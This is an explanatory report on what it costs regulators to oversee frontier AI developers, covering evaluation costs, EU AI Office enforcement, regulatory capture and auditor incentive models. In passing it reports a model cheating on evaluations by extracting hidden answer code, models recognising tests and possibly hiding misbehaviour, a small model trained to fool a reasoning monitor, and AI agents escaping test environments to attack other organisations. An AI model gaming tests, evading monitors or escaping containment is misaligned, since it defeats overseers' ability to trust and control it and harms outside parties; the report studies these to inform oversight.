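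Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is less pessimistic about the rising costs. It argues that models cost more to run because they complete longer tasks. On tasks of the length they complete half the time, it says, they still cost about 3 per cent as much as a human, and this share hasn't risen as models have improved. If that is right, METR's six runs per task cost about 18 per cent of one human attempt, so the human attempts for a new test cost more than the model runs until about six models have taken it.

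### Better systems are harder to measure

Saving money on test runs can also give a regulator the wrong answer. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time the same task takes a person, from thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lifted the estimated time horizon of the best models on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. AISI's time horizon was stricter than METR's, with an 80 per cent success rate. A regulator that used the lower limit to save money would have greatly underestimated these models. More tokens don't help on every task, though. On a test of health advice, every model stopped improving within its usual token limit.

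Evaluators also have too few long tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May it was warning that it couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The Decoder, a news site, reported that only five of the tasks are that long. The AI Security Institute has only six hacking tasks of eight hours or more, and only a few human attempts at them.

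METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June added another difficulty. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR had to decide what to do with such runs, and the result depended almost entirely on that decision:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
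| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model wasn't far beyond its rivals, but it based this mainly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. A regulator would probably struggle to defend a fine in court with this table, because the developer's lawyers could choose whichever row suited their case.

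Cheating also makes testing more labour-intensive. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and then several people check them.

The worst problem for a regulator is a model that can tell when it is being tested. Chan told Axios that models are learning to recognise evaluations, so testers have to guess how they would behave otherwise. METR saw substantial signs of this in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about the environment it was in. METR found the model's open misbehaviour reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model behaved much better, METR would worry that training had taught it to hide misbehaviour. No outside test could settle that question without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

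A model that hides its behaviour lowers the detection rate, d. If the rate falls from 80 to 40 per cent, the regulator has to test twice as often for the same deterrent effect, which doubles its testing costs even if the price of each test stays the same. Hidden behaviour also makes a clean report harder to interpret, because the regulator may have tested properly and still missed something.

### Ways to spend less

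The cheapest source of information is the developer, because a questionnaire costs almost nothing compared with an inspection. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the answers made it more confident that its measurements weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August. The value of such answers depends on what happens to a company that lies, so a legal duty to disclose, with penalties for false answers, should make them more reliable.

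Testers can also share their work. METR has released its testing platform for free, and at least one government unit uses it. Hugging Face complains that laboratories, academics, auditors and journalists keep paying for the same tests, and estimates that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the techniques for shortening tests combined. Shortening works well for simple question-and-answer tests, where a hundredth of the computing can give nearly the same ranking. For tests of agents, it reduces the computing by a factor of 2 to 3.5 at best.

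Regulators could not share everything, because developers can train their models on published tests, deliberately or by accident. Cisco's chief AI scientist told Axios that if every model scores 95 per cent on a test, they may have been trained on it. Regulators could safely share software, methods and old results, but they would have to keep the current questions secret and go on paying for new ones.

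Automation looks more promising. Many models work through a problem in written reasoning before they answer, and another AI system can read that reasoning for signs of trouble. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November describes experiments in which this was highly effective when a model's secret task was too hard to do without reasoning. It worked largely because the models nearly always wrote down their plan to evade the monitor. METR hopes to find out how much weaker, and so cheaper, a monitor can be than the model it watches. The method fails if a developer trains its model to write innocent-looking reasoning. METR also mentions that a small model trained directly against a much larger monitor learned to fool it. AISI is developing ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheap ones.

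A regulator can also oversee fewer companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents inside four developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, over one month. METR now thinks it better to assess a whole company periodically than to assess each model on release, and it has listed a second round for August to October. The cost then depends on the number of companies and how often each is assessed, however many models they release. Periodic assessment also addresses an objection from Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research, who argues that a dangerous model could already do harm during training or internal tests.

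Overseeing only the leading developers lowers the total cost, F + nm, but raises the fixed cost per developer. This approach suits dangers that appear first in the most advanced systems. But Gundlach and colleagues cite evidence that models anyone can download trail the best ones by a few months to a year, so the regulator has about that long before the same abilities appear in models it doesn't oversee.

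### One developer for one year

These prices give a rough estimate of what it costs to oversee one leading developer for a year. In the low case, the developer supplies most of the information and the regulator shares the cost of new tests among four developers. In the high case, the regulator builds its own tests, works inside the company and ends up in court. Staff costs cover getting access, writing the tasks and analysing the results, so those jobs have no separate rows.

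| Item | Low case | High case | Source of the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 10 people at $250,000: $2.5m | 40 people at $500,000: $20m | Assumed |
| Running tests | 3 models at $10,000: $0.03m | 8 models at $276,000: $2.2m | METR's run count and AISI's prices; number of models and long tasks assumed |
| New tests | A quarter of 30 eight-hour tasks: $0.03m | 30 forty-hour tasks and 10 software flaws: $1.7m | METR's pay rates and the prices Axios reported; quantities assumed |
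| Secure facilities | $0.25m | $5m | Assumed |
| Investigations | $0.25m | $5m | Assumed |
| Cost of oversight, c_R | $3.1m | $33.9m | |
| Court | 0 | $10m | Assumed |
| Total | $3.1m | $43.9m | |

The $276,000 covers 1,000 ordinary runs at AISI's maximum of $60 each, plus six attempts at each of 30 week-long tasks. A week-long attempt might use a billion tokens. AISI's most expensive run cost about $1.20 per million tokens if it used its whole budget. At that rate, each week-long attempt would cost $1,200, and all 180 would cost $216,000.

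For a developer with yearly revenue of $50 billion, oversight would cost between 0.006 and 0.09 per cent of revenue. For a developer with $1 billion, the same work would cost between 0.3 and 4.4 per cent.

The assumed rows make up most of the total, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction. METR's funding needs provide one independent check on the low case. At the end of 2025, METR said that each of its three main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. That is about $15 million in total, or $3.75 million for each of the four developers in its risk report. This figure includes some research spending, but it leaves out the cost of tokens, which METR gets free, and of going to court, which METR never has to do.

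Staff are the largest cost in both cases. Running the tests is a small part for now, at about 1 per cent of c_R in the low case and 7 per cent in the high one. If running the best models becomes three times more expensive each year, the tests in the high case will go from $2.2 million to nearly $20 million after two years, as much as the staff cost.

If the regulator's adoption revenue in the model, b_R, is a levy of 0.1 per cent on the developer's sales, the large developer would pay $50 million. The regulator's cost, c_R, would be between 6 and 68 per cent of b_R, so both the low and high cases would meet the basic condition for conditional trust, c_R < b_R. Alalawi and colleagues used low and high values of 12.5 and 125 per cent. If only half of users could refuse the system, an idle regulator would lose just $25 million, and the high case would no longer meet the condition. The small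 developer would pay $1 million, less than a third of the cost in even the low case, so the regulator would need other funding to inspect it properly.

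## Do today's regulators have the capacity the models assume?

By the estimate above, overseeing one leading developer takes 10 to 40 staff and $3 million to $34 million a year, excluding the cost of any court case. The regulator in the models also has the legal power to inspect and fine developers. As of late 2026, no public body has the staff, money and legal powers to oversee the whole industry. The European Union's AI Office comes closest. It has strong powers, but its safety unit is barely larger than the 40 staff that overseeing a single developer could take.

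### Regulators and testers

The table compares the main bodies in Europe, Britain and the United States that monitor frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems.

| Body | Role | What it can compel | Money and staff | Example of its work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Regulator | Information, access to models, corrections; fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | €46.5 million at its launch; over 140 staff, over 40 of them on AI safety | Two rounds of questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 |
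| UK AI Security Institute | Tester by agreement | Nothing | £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff | Tests of leading models before release |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tester by agreement | Nothing | A unit of NIST, the US standards agency | A 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Regulator of business conduct in general | Documents and testimony; orders against unfair or deceptive conduct | About $425 million in 2025, for most of the economy | Orders in 2025 for information about companion chatbots |
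| New York's RAISE Act office | Regulator from 2027 | Safety plans and incident reports; penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Part of the state's Department of Financial Services | The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services | Regulator | Safety plans and incident reports; penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Staff of two existing state offices | The law has applied since January 2026 |

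Britain's institute has more technical staff than the AI Office has in its whole safety unit, but it can't compel a developer to do anything, and neither can CAISI. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that neither CAISI nor the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, has a mandate to demand reports of AI incidents or to enforce anything. In 2025 the US government also redirected CAISI towards standards and innovation, and CAISI's evaluations now concentrate on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks.

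The FTC's powers are poorly suited to overseeing AI developers. It can pursue a developer that lies about its safety testing, but no federal statute specifies how much testing a developer must do. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, only for breaking a specific rule or an earlier order.

The two state laws target the right companies, but their penalties are tiny by the industry's standards. A $3 million penalty equals about 24 minutes of revenue for a developer that takes in $65 billion a year.

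### Four months of enforcement in Europe

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and underlie most chatbots and AI agents. Their developers must document each model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, such as cyberattacks or loss of human control, and report serious incidents.

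These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, couldn't enforce them for the first year. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines. The Commission's AI Office does this work.

The office's powers escalate in steps. It may start with a structured dialogue, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*, and can then request information. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) adds that the Commission can require a developer to correct a problem and fine it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

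The office sent its first requests within a month. Mätzler, a lawyer who saw the process at first hand and whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which is probably too late, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already quoted a spokesman's confirmation on 26 August. By then, more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests.

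The requests came in two sets. One covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release. The other went to developers that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. According to Mondaq, the 30 companies were in this second set. Much of the first round of requests therefore concerned copyright and paperwork rather than dangerous models.

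Companies probably had to reply to the letters, even though, as Mätzler notes, they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, when the office oversees AI systems rather than the models inside them, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it sends a false or misleading reply. For general-purpose models, however, the Act requires developers to supply what the Commission asks for and allows fines if they don't. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had also told the European Parliament that requests would become mandatory in August.

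In October, the Commission publicly named OpenAI and Anthropic for the first time, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported. Both companies had admitted that their AI agents attacked other organisations during tests. On 6 November the office sent them further questions, asking how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

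The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. Although some headlines had announced an investigation in October, the Commission was still at the lowest formal stage nearly five months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This is quick compared with its competition cases, which often take years, but slow compared with AI development, since a developer may have replaced the model by the time a case begins.

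### Does the law cover a model in testing?

The companies may also have a defence, since some lawyers argue that the AI Act applies only to models on the market, and the agents were still in testing when they escaped. A Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the office won't apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested a different argument, that the incidents may reveal a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

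On the official's view, the office has authority over an escape only after it happens, so it could punish harm but not inspect the test site beforehand. On the other view, it could examine how a developer contains its models before anything goes wrong. Mehta points out that the Act imposes some duties during development but largely leaves out tools that a developer builds only for its own use. If a court accepts the official's view, a bigger inspection budget won't help the office oversee those tools.

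### Seventy-one people

Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports Virkkunen's mid-2026 figures that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Only about half of the total enforced the AI Act. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) reports that the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance have 71 people combined, and that the Commission expects about 40 more posts in the two units during 2027.

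Overseeing four leading developers in the way estimated above would take 40 people in the low case, which is the office's whole safety unit, and 160 in the high case. *Lawfare's How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a think tank, for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The match is partly luck, since the estimate rests on rough assumptions, but by either figure the present team is well under half the size needed for thorough oversight.

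The office also has duties beyond watching four companies. On 2 December 2026, it became responsible, with national authorities, for enforcing a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Bertuzzi's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (2025) reported plans for 53 extra staff to handle other new duties.

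The EU AI Office has also been slow to recruit experts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found in 2025 that the office had attracted some strong researchers but had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser post had closed in December 2024. By the start of enforcement in August 2026, the office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as adviser. A panel of 60 independent experts also supports the office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), but the panel had only recently held its first meeting.

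### What a 3 per cent fine deters

Under the EU's cap, the maximum penalty, u, for a developer with a turnover of $65 billion is $1.95 billion. If a safeguard costs $500 million (c_P), the developer can expect to save money by skipping it whenever the chance of receiving that fine is below c_P/u, which is 500/1,950, or about 26 per cent.

That is harder to achieve than it sounds, because a developer pays only if several steps all succeed. Suppose the office has a 60 per cent chance of examining the safeguard, a 70 per cent chance of then noticing the violation, and a 60 per cent chance of then imposing a fine that survives appeal. The overall chance that the developer pays is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent, so the developer is slightly better off breaking the rule.

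The 26 per cent also assumes the largest possible fine, paid at once. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Penalty | Saving | Chance of a fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine, paid at once | $1.95bn | $0.5bn | 26% |
| Half the maximum | $0.98bn | $0.5bn | 51% |
| Paid four years later, when the developer earns 15% a year on its money | $1.11bn in today's terms | $0.5bn | 45% |
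| Developer saves the money three years running before one fine | $1.95bn | $1.5bn | 77% |
| Safeguard costs more than 3% of turnover | $1.95bn | $2bn | Impossible |
| Fine plus an order that costs $3.25bn in lost European sales | $5.2bn | $0.5bn | 10% |

The last row assumes that a fifth of the developer's sales are in Europe and that the Commission keeps the developer's model off the European market for three months. An order like that would deter far more than the fine, but it would also take the model away from European customers, so the Commission might hesitate to issue one.

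Delay can cost a developer more than the safeguard itself. If a new model would raise the developer's sales by a tenth, each year of delay costs $6.5 billion in revenue, so a delay of about 110 days costs as much as the maximum fine. As in the race model, the penalty is small compared with the revenue at stake.

The maximum fine is larger relative to turnover for small companies. Below a turnover of €500 million, the flat limit of €15 million exceeds the percentage limit, and for a company with €50 million in sales it amounts to 30 per cent of turnover. Under the American state laws, fines can instead be too small to deter violations. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so even if the state were certain to catch every violation, it would have to prove 500 of them to offset a saving of $500 million.

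### Reasons not to look

A regulator with enough staff may still prefer not to use them. The Commission's fines go into the EU's general budget, so the AI Office gets no money for catching violations. It does have other motives, such as professional pride and the wish to avoid the embarrassment of a disaster on its watch.

The European Commission's *European AI Office* describes the office as also supporting the development and adoption of trustworthy AI, and four of its six units deal with matters such as robotics, innovation and health. If users' trust were conditional, this second mission would give the office a reason to check. But if users adopt AI regardless, strict enforcement only slows down what the office is supposed to encourage.

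Political pressure raises v, the cost of punishing. Bloomberg notes that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and that formal cases could increase tensions. A trade dispute would burden the whole Commission, including people with no interest in AI safety.

The effect can be large. In the earlier example, oversight costs 0.5, the net catch reward is 1.5 and a third of developers are unsafe on average. If political retaliation adds 0.5 to v, the net reward falls to 1 and the unsafe share rises to half. If instead each check also loses officials 0.25 in goodwill, for instance because a developer stops cooperating or hiring from the agency, the unsafe share is (0.5 + 0.25)/1.5, also half. With both changes, it is three quarters.

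That goodwill is valuable because regulators depend on developers for information. The European Commission has developers submit their own safety frameworks, model reports and notices of serious incidents. Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall view and had sometimes learned of cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves don't always know what their agents are doing. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, such as those about computing use and test results.

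The value of a test depends on the tester's access to the model. Mehta proposes counting an hour of testing in full if the tester can see the model's internals, but as a fifth of an hour if the tester has only the public interface. These weights are placeholders rather than measurements, but a regulator that reports 1,000 hours of outside testing may have done the equivalent of far fewer hours with access to internals.

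### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. A rule that favours a few companies is worth a lot to each of them, so they lobby hard for it. Its cost is spread over millions of customers, each of whom loses too little to organise against it. Politicians and officials respond to the groups that bring them votes, money or expertise.

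Capture can also produce strict rules. Stigler thought that established companies often want regulation that keeps out competitors, so a large AI developer might welcome strict licensing that start-ups can't afford. A developer's request for regulation therefore doesn't show whether it wants safety, protection from rivals, or both.

The evidence on regulatory capture in AI is only suggestive. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss, and 13 mentioned advocacy. The interviews provide informed opinions about how capture happens but don't measure how often it succeeds.

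Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model regulation as a sequence of moves. A government decides whether to regulate, companies comply or evade, the regulator cracks down or tolerates the evasion, and companies may finally leave the market. They say evasion persists when governments lack technical capacity or political will. Their examples of regulatory capture are the French developer Mistral's influence on EU policy and the Irish privacy regulator's failure to enforce data protection law against technology companies.

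In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion, a record under the GDPR. It had not planned a fine and imposed one only after a board of European regulators overruled it. The case supports the suspicion of capture, but it also suggests letting bodies with less to lose review the decision as a remedy.

The AI Office's record so far doesn't look like regulatory capture either. Within four months of gaining its powers, it questioned two of the richest AI companies twice, despite the American government's hostility. It is harder to predict whether the Office would fine them, because questions do a company little harm and give it little reason to retaliate.

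### How other supervisors pay their way

Defenders of public regulation reply that governments have dealt with these problems before. Fees can give an agency money that doesn't depend on yearly budget fights, a statutory duty can force it to inspect, and an independent board can protect it from ministers. Nuclear, aviation and bank supervisors use combinations of these.

| Supervisor | Who pays | How it watches |
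|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Mostly reactor operators and other licence holders, through annual fees and hourly charges | Inspectors work full-time at every nuclear plant |
| US Federal Aviation Administration | Mostly passengers and airlines, through taxes on tickets and fuel | Its own inspectors, plus manufacturers' employees who certify on its behalf |
| European Central Bank, as bank supervisor | Banks, through an annual fee | A dedicated team for each large bank |

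The bank supervisor, a useful comparison for the AI Office, collects more than €600 million a year from roughly 110 large banking groups, or about €6 million each. That is within the range estimated for an AI developer, so the estimated amounts aren't unusual for European supervision. A levy of 0.05 per cent on a turnover of $65 billion would raise $32.5 million, nearly enough to cover the high case.

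The Commission already charges large online platforms a fee for supervision under the Digital Services Act, capped at 0.05 per cent of their worldwide net income. Because the cap is based on income, a platform that makes a loss pays nothing. An AI developer can have large sales and still lose money, so a fee for AI oversight would have to be based on turnover or on the work involved.

Fees can give a regulator the money it needs but can also weaken its motive to be strict with the companies that pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American savings banks funded their supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, and some lenders could choose between it and other agencies. Washington Mutual alone provided more than a tenth of the agency's revenue. The agency was lenient, Washington Mutual failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the agency. An AI regulator funded by fees from four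 or five developers would depend on each of them even more. A compulsory fee that developers can't escape by choosing another regulator avoids the worst of this problem.

Nuclear inspection comes close to the fixed checking rate that works well in the inspection game. Every American reactor receives a basic programme of inspections however good its record, and poor performance brings more. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the Commission may request information and evaluate a model but does not have to, so its AI Office can stop checking in quiet years. A duty to examine every leading developer each year would prevent the office from doing so.

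Mehta suggests borrowing from bank regulation instead. Banks with riskier assets must hold more capital, and developers with riskier models would similarly face tighter controls. One proposed measure multiplies a model's training compute by its autonomy and its reach (how many systems and users it could affect). The coordinating agency would keep some discretion, but it would have to respond publicly to the numbers, which would make inaction harder to hide.

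The weakness is in the score's inputs. A powerful model in a sealed test environment has almost no reach, so it would score near zero. Mehta recognises this problem and corrects it with a minimum value. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a supposedly isolated environment, so their score would have depended almost entirely on that minimum.

Independent boards offer less protection than their legal form suggests. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, although the statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The EU's scientific panel is independent but only advises. Mehta also notes that American rules for labelling financial companies as systemically important became stricter in 2023 and that a 2026 proposal would partly loosen them, so even mature supervision changes with elections.

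The comparison with older industries also fails in other ways. Nuclear and bank supervisors have decades of accidents and failures to learn from, and they broadly agree on what to measure, such as radiation or capital. AI evaluators still disagree about how to score a model that cheats. A reactor also can't be moved, whereas a developer can keep a product out of Europe. Lancieri and colleagues note that Meta and Apple have delayed or withheld AI products there.

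The closest parallel to AI's shortage of expertise is in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees carry out much of the certification of the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft better than the agency's own staff did. Boeing employees withheld information from the agency about flight-control software that was later involved in two crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The agency had far more money and experience than the AI Office has, but it still depended on Boeing to tell it what to look at.

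## Can private auditors and insurers supply the oversight?

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed that an AI developer be required to hire an outside body to regulate it, and that the government regulate that body. The aim is for governments to use private expertise without letting a company largely certify its own products, as Boeing did. Hadfield and Clark first released the idea in 2019, and *Regulatory Markets* (2026) gives the current version.

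### A market for regulators

A regulatory market works in four steps:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and leaves the method open.
2. Private regulators, which can be companies or non-profits, apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve that outcome.
3. Every developer must buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and can switch later.
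4. The government keeps measuring the results, and it can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients fall short.

The developer pays the private regulator's fees. The contract between them, backed by the government, lets the regulator impose requirements and collect fines.

Hadfield and Clark use the example of testing whether a model could help terrorists make biological weapons. The government would appoint a group of experts, who would license only testing companies whose work justified high confidence that a model couldn't provide such help. The experts would start with that loose principle and make it more specific as they learned which tests worked.

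In theory, the licence guarantees quality, so private regulators compete only on cost and efficiency. One that found a cheaper way to run a reliable test would win clients. Private regulators could also raise money from investors and offer shares to their engineers, which a public agency can't do. If several countries licensed the same regulator, it could spread the cost of designing its tests across all of them.

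But developers also have a reason to prefer whichever licensed regulator finds the fewest problems. If the government can't tell a thorough regulator from a cursory one, the cursory one can charge less, cause less trouble and keep its licence. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this danger, citing the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had no formal government oversight and were protected from liability for their mistakes. They reply that a government would find it easier to watch five or ten regulators than 1,000 companies, and that rival regulators would have a reason to expose one another's cheating.

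That reply is weaker for the most advanced AI, where the number of leading developers is closer to four than to 1,000. Hadfield and Clark themselves doubt that two or three companies could support a competitive market. Competition also duplicates the fixed cost of oversight. Suppose a regulator spends $12 million a year maintaining a set of tests and $5 million applying them to each developer. One regulator could oversee four developers for $32 million, while three competing regulators would spend $56 million. Competition would have to save $24 million a year elsewhere to make up the difference. Regulatory markets therefore seem better suited to the many companies that build AI products for banks or hospitals.

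### Developers that can see how good the auditor is

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) turned the proposal into an evolutionary model with 50 private regulators and 50 developers. The journal version (Bova et al., 2024) calls the private regulators auditors.

An auditor first decides whether to invest in good tools and staff. A good auditor catches an unsafe developer 60 per cent of the time, and a poor one never does. The investment costs 1, which the auditor can't recover from its clients, so its net profit is −1 instead of 0. Developers see which kind of auditor they have before they choose how to build. Some always build safely, some never do, and some build safely only under a good auditor.

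Two developers then compete in the race described earlier. If an auditor catches an unsafe developer, the auditor slows it to half the speed of a safe one. The table shows what a developer earns per step when the risk of disaster is 60 per cent and cutting corners raises its speed to 1.5.

| Auditor | Rival | Developer builds safely | Developer builds unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Safe | 49 | 60 |
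| Poor | Unsafe | −1 | 30 |
| Good | Safe | 49 | 44 |
| Good | Unsafe | 39 | 25 |

Under a poor auditor, unsafe building pays better whatever the rival does. Under a good one, safe building does. (Both versions of the paper leave the speed advantage out of one payoff, and the table restores it. Safe building also wins under a good auditor with the payoff as printed. Both versions print the conditions for the dilemma zone with the inequalities reversed.)

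With these numbers, the auditor only has to catch more than about 42 per cent of unsafe developers for safe building to spread. The auditor in the earlier example, who had a 32 per cent chance of finding a given fault, would not be good enough.

### Why bounties dry up

Good auditing loses money, so the government has to pay for it, but in the model the government can't tell which auditors are good. Bova and colleagues compare two ways of paying auditors. A bounty rewards an auditor for catching an unsafe developer. A "vigilant" payment goes to every auditor, but the government takes it back from any auditor that misses unsafe development it should have found. The table shows what auditors earn under each scheme when the payment is 1.2.

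| What developers do | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, poor auditor | Vigilant payment, good auditor | Vigilant payment, poor auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always build safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always build unsafely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Build safely only under a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most because it describes developers that respond to the quality of their auditor. A good auditor makes these developers build safely, so it catches nobody and never collects a bounty. It therefore loses 1 by being good. Other auditors see this and remain low-quality, and developers go on building unsafely.

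A larger bounty doesn't solve the problem, because once developers respond to good auditors, even a bounty of 100 leaves a good auditor with a payoff of −1. A bounty above 1.67 would make good auditing profitable if developers built unsafely whatever the auditor did, since a good auditor would then collect it 60 per cent of the time.

This result is worse than in the inspection game, where paying regulators for catching unsafe developers kept two thirds of developers safe on average. The results differ because developers in the inspection game can't tell whether the regulator they meet will check, so some take the risk and get caught. Here they know, and they take the risk only when the regulator won't check. Actual developers are probably somewhere in between. A company knows who its auditor is and roughly how many experts the auditor employs, but it may not know what a surprise inspection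 will cover.

Software companies have had success paying bounties to outsiders who report security flaws. However, as Bova et al. point out, those companies offer the money themselves and usually face no punishment when someone finds a flaw. A state bounty that led to penalties would give developers a reason to hide problems. It might also tempt auditors to exaggerate or invent them, especially once real violations became rare.

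### Paying for deterrence

Under the vigilant payment, a good auditor with responsive developers earns 0.2 and a poor one earns nothing, so good auditing spreads. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being a good auditor, which is 1. If poor auditors also catch unsafe developers with probability p_l, the payment must exceed 1/(1 − p_l²), which is 1.33 for p_l = 0.5. The square is presumably there because each race has two developers and the auditor has to catch both to keep its payment.

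Safety is still incomplete. When all auditors are good, developers that always build safely behave the same as those that do so only under a good auditor. The numbers of each type therefore drift at random, as they did for attentive and inattentive users under conditional trust. If always-safe developers come to dominate, a poor auditor earns 1.2 and a good one only 0.2, because there are no unsafe systems for the poor auditor to miss. Auditors then stop investing, and unsafe building becomes profitable again.

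A larger payment keeps more auditors good, but with the values above, a payment over 2.78 also keeps them working where developers won't change their behaviour. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend a payment only slightly above the minimum, unless unsafe AI would do a lot of harm to people outside the industry.

### Auditors compared with a government regulator

Bova and colleagues also model a government regulator that catches 60 per cent of unsafe developers and always makes the effort to check. This regulator reduces risk more than the auditors do. Every developer in the dilemma zone builds safely, because the regulator never goes through a period of poor checking.

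The auditors do better where the risk is low. If the risk of disaster is 20 per cent, developers build unsafely even under a good auditor. Two unsafe developers earn 60 each if nobody checks them and about 44 each if the government regulator keeps catching them and slowing them down. Under the vigilant payment, auditors stop checking, because a good auditor that faces unsafe developers earns −0.57. Bova and colleagues see this as an advantage because a government seldom knows the risk in advance, while the auditors stop by themselves where caution would lower developers' earnings overall.

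That conclusion depends on two generous assumptions. One is that only developers' earnings count. Auditors give up whenever they can't change developers' behaviour, which can happen even when a disaster would mostly hurt other people. Bova and colleagues address part of this problem by also counting harm to outsiders. They find that private auditing then improves welfare in many more situations and that over-regulation eventually stops being an important concern. At that point, however, the auditors' readiness to give up is no longer an advantage over a regulator that keeps checking.

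The other assumption is that the government knows when an auditor has missed something.

### Who notices what the auditor missed?

In the model, a poor auditor with an unsafe client always loses its payment. Suppose instead that the government discovers only a share m of these failures. A poor auditor then keeps its payment g with probability 1 − m, and being good is worthwhile only if

g − 1 > (1 − m)g, which simplifies to mg > 1.

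If the payment is 1.2 times the cost of oversight, the government has to discover at least 83 per cent of the failures. If it discovers half of them, the payment has to exceed 2 times the cost, and if it discovers a tenth, 10 times. The high estimate for overseeing one leading developer is $33.9 million a year. At that cost, a government that discovered a tenth of failures would have to pay about $339 million a year per developer, or nearly $1.4 billion for four.

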